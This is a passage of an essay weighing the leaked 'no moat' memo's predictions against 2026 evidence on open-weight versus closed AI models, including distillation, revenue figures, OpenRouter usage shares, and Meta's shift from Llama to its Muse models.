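Outsiders can't tell how much of this progress comes from training on the outputs of closed models. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none included the description of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Distillation should work better for these companies than it did for the Koala team. Gudibande and colleagues expected that a developer with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's behaviour, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have good base models. A lag of a few months also fits with waiting for a closed model to appear and then learning from it, but companies that read the same papers and hire similar researchers might trail by a few months without copying. Copying alone also doesn't easily explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on long coding projects, because the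 teacher's ability roughly limits what an imitation can do.

If distillation turns out to be important, that would support half of Sernau's first prediction, because open models could follow closed ones closely and at low cost. It would weaken the other half, because open models would depend on someone else building the stronger model first.

### Laptops and better algorithms

Sernau was right to take small models seriously. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, August 2026) called a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba "truly astonishing". The model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the index and came within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, and Willison later ran it on his laptop. Epoch AI had already found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as frontier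 models released a year or less before them.

A model that is cheap to run can still be expensive to train. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3.1 models well past the point that would have used computation most efficiently, because longer training gives better results at the same running cost. It then used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve them further. Epoch found that developers of recent open-weight models used about 20 times more data per parameter than researchers considered optimal in 2022. Alibaba is also a large company, and its Qwen 3.8 models include one with 2.4 trillion parameters. Volunteers can use and adapt the small models, but they mostly depend on companies like these for pretraining.

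Better algorithms are the other development in Sernau's favour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that they have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, at most 2.6 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. If algorithms matter so much, a large community of clever outsiders might seem to have a good chance against a laboratory.

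But finding and testing these ideas takes a lot of computing power, which Kaplan still considers perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become worthwhile only in large ones. In his invented example, a design that uses only part of the model for each token is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A hobbyist who tried it at the smaller scale might reasonably give up on it.

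Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research labour and computing power combine:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Suppose a volunteer community had ten times as much labour as a laboratory but a thousandth of its computing power. It would progress at 10^0.55 × 0.001^0.45 ≈ 0.16 times the laboratory's speed. To keep pace with that computing power, it would need about 280 times the laboratory's labour. The exponents are rough, though, and volunteers can also use any method that a laboratory publishes.

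## Did customers stop paying for closed models, and did Meta win?

Customers still pay for closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Open-weight models now handle most of the work on some developer platforms, but they account for a much smaller share of the spending. Meta, which Sernau called the "one clear winner", has lost the lead in open models to Chinese companies and has kept some of its own models closed. Google published small models, as he advised, but it also kept its best ones closed.

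### Revenue

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in that quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But its annual rate did not change between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

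Neither company makes a reliable profit. OpenAI's adjusted losses grew in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. These losses don't confirm Sernau's third prediction, which was about whether customers would pay.

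Anthropic is a good test of that prediction because, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains, most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by the token rather than by subscription. These customers can compare prices and send their requests to a cheaper model, so free competitors should reduce this part of Anthropic's revenue first. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Without them, revenue would have grown by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion. This suggests some pressure on prices, but competition from other closed models could have caused some or all of it.

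### Who uses open models?

Revenue doesn't show how many customers chose a free model instead. Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to measure this in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, which cites the leaked memo as the most famous statement of the view that AI is a commodity. They used data from OpenRouter, a platform where developers can buy access to many companies' models. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens there and earned more than 95% of the revenue, and they cost about six times as much as open ones.

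Nagle and Yue also looked for cases where developers bought a closed model even though an open one cost less and scored higher on benchmarks. If all these developers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. They estimated that the whole market missed out on $24.8 billion in savings in 2025. They suggested that the cost of switching, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models might explain these choices, but they could not separate the causes with their data.

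Usage changed quickly in 2026. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, gives these figures for paid use of OpenRouter, except for closed models' share of spending in January, which follows from the others:

| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Price of a million tokens, closed models | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Price of a million tokens, open models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
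| Closed price divided by open price | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Closed models' share of spending | about 90% | 72% |

Nicolas stresses that the premium for closed models grew. In the same figures, open models' share of spending almost tripled in nine months, from about 10% to 28%.

Developers nevertheless spent more on closed models. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that total spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November. If closed models' share of spending was still about 72% in November, spending on them rose about sixfold, while spending on open models rose about twentyfold. In the latest four weeks, however, total spending hardly changed, even though paid token use rose 39%.

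OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue put it at just under 1% of all spending on running language models. EconoTimes notes that OpenRouter's figures exclude subscriptions and direct purchases from AI companies, and many customers buy closed models in those ways. The platform makes switching between models easy, so it probably attracts developers who care about price. A similar service run by the software company Vercel shows the same trend, with open models processing 56% of tokens in August 2026 (Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Nathan Lambert, who collects such data, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" (Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*).

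Data from these platforms also leaves out companies that run open models themselves. In November 2026, a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

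According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so this use doesn't appear in any AI company's revenue.

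Airbnb's customised Qwen models are close to what Sernau had in mind, a business adapting a free model for its own purposes. But DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had built into a larger system could take six months. Replacing a closed model could take just as long, so some customers may stay even when a cheaper model would meet their needs.

### Has the third prediction failed?

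Sernau predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was comparable in quality. The argument against him is that customers had comparable free models and still paid for closed ones. The developers Nagle and Yue studied bought closed models that cost more and scored lower than open ones. On this view, customers want not only quality but also a reliable service, a supplier they trust and a finished product, and Sernau wrote little about these.

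The prediction may not have had a fair test if benchmark scores make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the most impressive improvements in closed models. Kimi K3's low score on the newer version of Terminal-Bench illustrates the problem. Developers who ignored the benchmarks may have known from their own work that the closed model was better.

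This defence goes too far if every sale of a closed model counts as proof that the free ones weren't good enough, because then no amount of revenue could count against Sernau. A more useful test is what customers do when an open model is clearly good enough for a job. Airbnb's customer support and the growth of open models on OpenRouter suggest that they switch. Sernau seems to have been right about part of the market, but he did not expect customers to spend so much on the rest, where the best model is worth a higher price.

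Falling prices fit this account. Nicolas cites estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 10 to 13 each year. Running a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. A company that sold only models as good as GPT-3 would have lost nearly all its revenue per token. OpenAI avoided this because it kept releasing better models, and customers moved to them.

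High revenue doesn't prove that either company has a moat, however. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year and passed OpenAI's, which shows how quickly a competitor can grow in this market. This gives some support to the second half of the memo's title, "And Neither Does OpenAI", though the challenge came from a closed competitor rather than the open models Sernau had in mind.

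### The memo as an argument about valuations

The memo's title now often appears in a different debate, about the valuations of AI companies. According to Nicolas, it has become the main argument against them. Critics reason that models are interchangeable, so competition will push their price down to the cost of production, which is falling towards zero, and no developer can make a lasting profit. This argument requires only that there be several similar suppliers, even if all of them are closed, whereas Sernau's required open source to be one of them.

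Nicolas agrees that individual models quickly lose their value, but argues that their makers don't. Anthropic and OpenAI release a new model about every eight weeks. Open developers need about twice that long to catch up, and by then the premium has moved to a newer model. He says the two companies receive 86% of corporate spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier, and that Anthropic's gross margin is between 65% and 85%, depending on how you count payments to cloud companies and the cost of serving free users. He concludes that AI is a race, so we should look at who stays ahead rather than look for a moat.

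But gross margin leaves out most of the cost of staying ahead. Anthropic's total operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, more than its revenue, and it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. If few competitors can afford this, the high cost of entry is itself a moat. If several can, each may have to keep spending just to maintain its position.

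Anthropic doesn't seem to treat its position as secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. Companies tend to emphasise risks in such documents, but Mowshowitz also considers this automation Anthropic's core business plan. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, is more optimistic about the closed companies. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to be worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in five to ten years, within a small group that dominates the frontier. He expects open models to produce more total value, but spread across many firms. If he is right, the critics are wrong about these two valuations, and Sernau is still partly right about the importance of open models.

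### Meta after Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Maverick, one of the two models released, came second on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers without knowing which models wrote them. But Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, and the version developers could download ranked far lower. As with Koala two years earlier, voters had rated a model more highly than its abilities justified. Many developers were disappointed with Llama 4, and Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

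After Zuckerberg called for caution about openness in July 2025, Meta spent heavily on a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new series of models, and kept it closed.

Meta moved back towards openness on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough for a laptop. Meta had distilled them from the closed Muse Spark, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Meta also said it planned to release the parameters of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg warned against leaving advanced AI to a few companies or governments and called for American open models to be the best in the world.

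Zuckerberg also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Three years earlier, Llama 2's licence had forbidden developers from using the model to improve competing ones. Meta's change of view makes sense, because it was ahead in open models then and is now behind.

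In October 2026, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, below the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had not tested Muse Wonder Full.

Zuckerberg made two forecasts in his 2024 essay. The first, that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, was wrong. Llama 4 did not lead that year, and Meta has since put its effort into the Muse series.

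The second forecast, that most developers would begin to use mainly open source, has proved more accurate, though the shift toward open models came later than he suggested and Llama contributed little to it. Closed models still processed most tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, and open models didn't pass half until April 2026. Token share also doesn't measure how many developers use open models, since a few heavy users can account for much of the traffic. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). They processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens.

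### Who gained from the work on Llama?

Sernau expected Meta to benefit because outsiders were improving its design for free. Some of their work did help Meta, but much of it was just as useful to others. For example, a volunteer wrote llama.cpp to run LLaMA on a MacBook, and it now also runs models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Developers who had learned to adapt one open model could easily move to another, and many did when better ones appeared. DeepSeek used Llama itself when it distilled R1 into smaller models. Nolan writes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

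In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) model how companies choose how open to make their AI and how other developers then choose what to build on, using data from Hugging Face. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so companies must expect the rest to come later. This fits Meta's hopes in 2023 and 2024. But they infer the long-term benefits from companies' decisions to be open, and a company can expect benefits that never arrive. Meta needed developers to keep building on its models, but they increasingly built on Chinese ones.

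Meta did get something it wanted, because AI models are now plentiful and cheap. Ben Thompson had argued in 2023 that Meta needed plentiful models and didn't need to own the best one. But every other company that uses AI has also gained, including Meta's competitors in advertising. Sernau imagined that free outside work would put Meta ahead. Three years later, Meta was spending heavily on its new division to catch up, which suggests it no longer thinks cheap models from others are enough.

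### What Google and OpenAI published

Google released the first Gemma models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024, nine months after the memo leaked. It built them with the same research and technology as Gemini, its closed flagship. The largest Gemma 3 model, released in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The two models have about 21 and 117 billion parameters, and the smaller one can run on a good laptop. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which is closed.

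Gemma closely follows Sernau's advice to publish the parameters of some small models, but it fits his reasons less well. He wanted Google to lead the open community because he thought customers would leave closed models, whereas Google has used Gemma to supplement a closed business. Chinese companies, rather than Google, lead the open community, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. OpenAI's change of stance is similarly limited, so it hardly meets the condition Sernau attached to his forecast about the company.

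Sernau's argument that secrecy could not hold has more support. The House report found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities extracted from American models, though the committees were arguing for tougher rules. Chan and Ortutay report that Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek of distillation. Distillation may be getting harder, however. According to Interconnects, developers could once train a model on another's complete answers, but the most valuable parts are now the complex simulated tasks companies use to train their agents, which are easier to hide.

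Even a short period of secrecy can be very profitable. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $23 billion in the four months that an open model takes to catch up.
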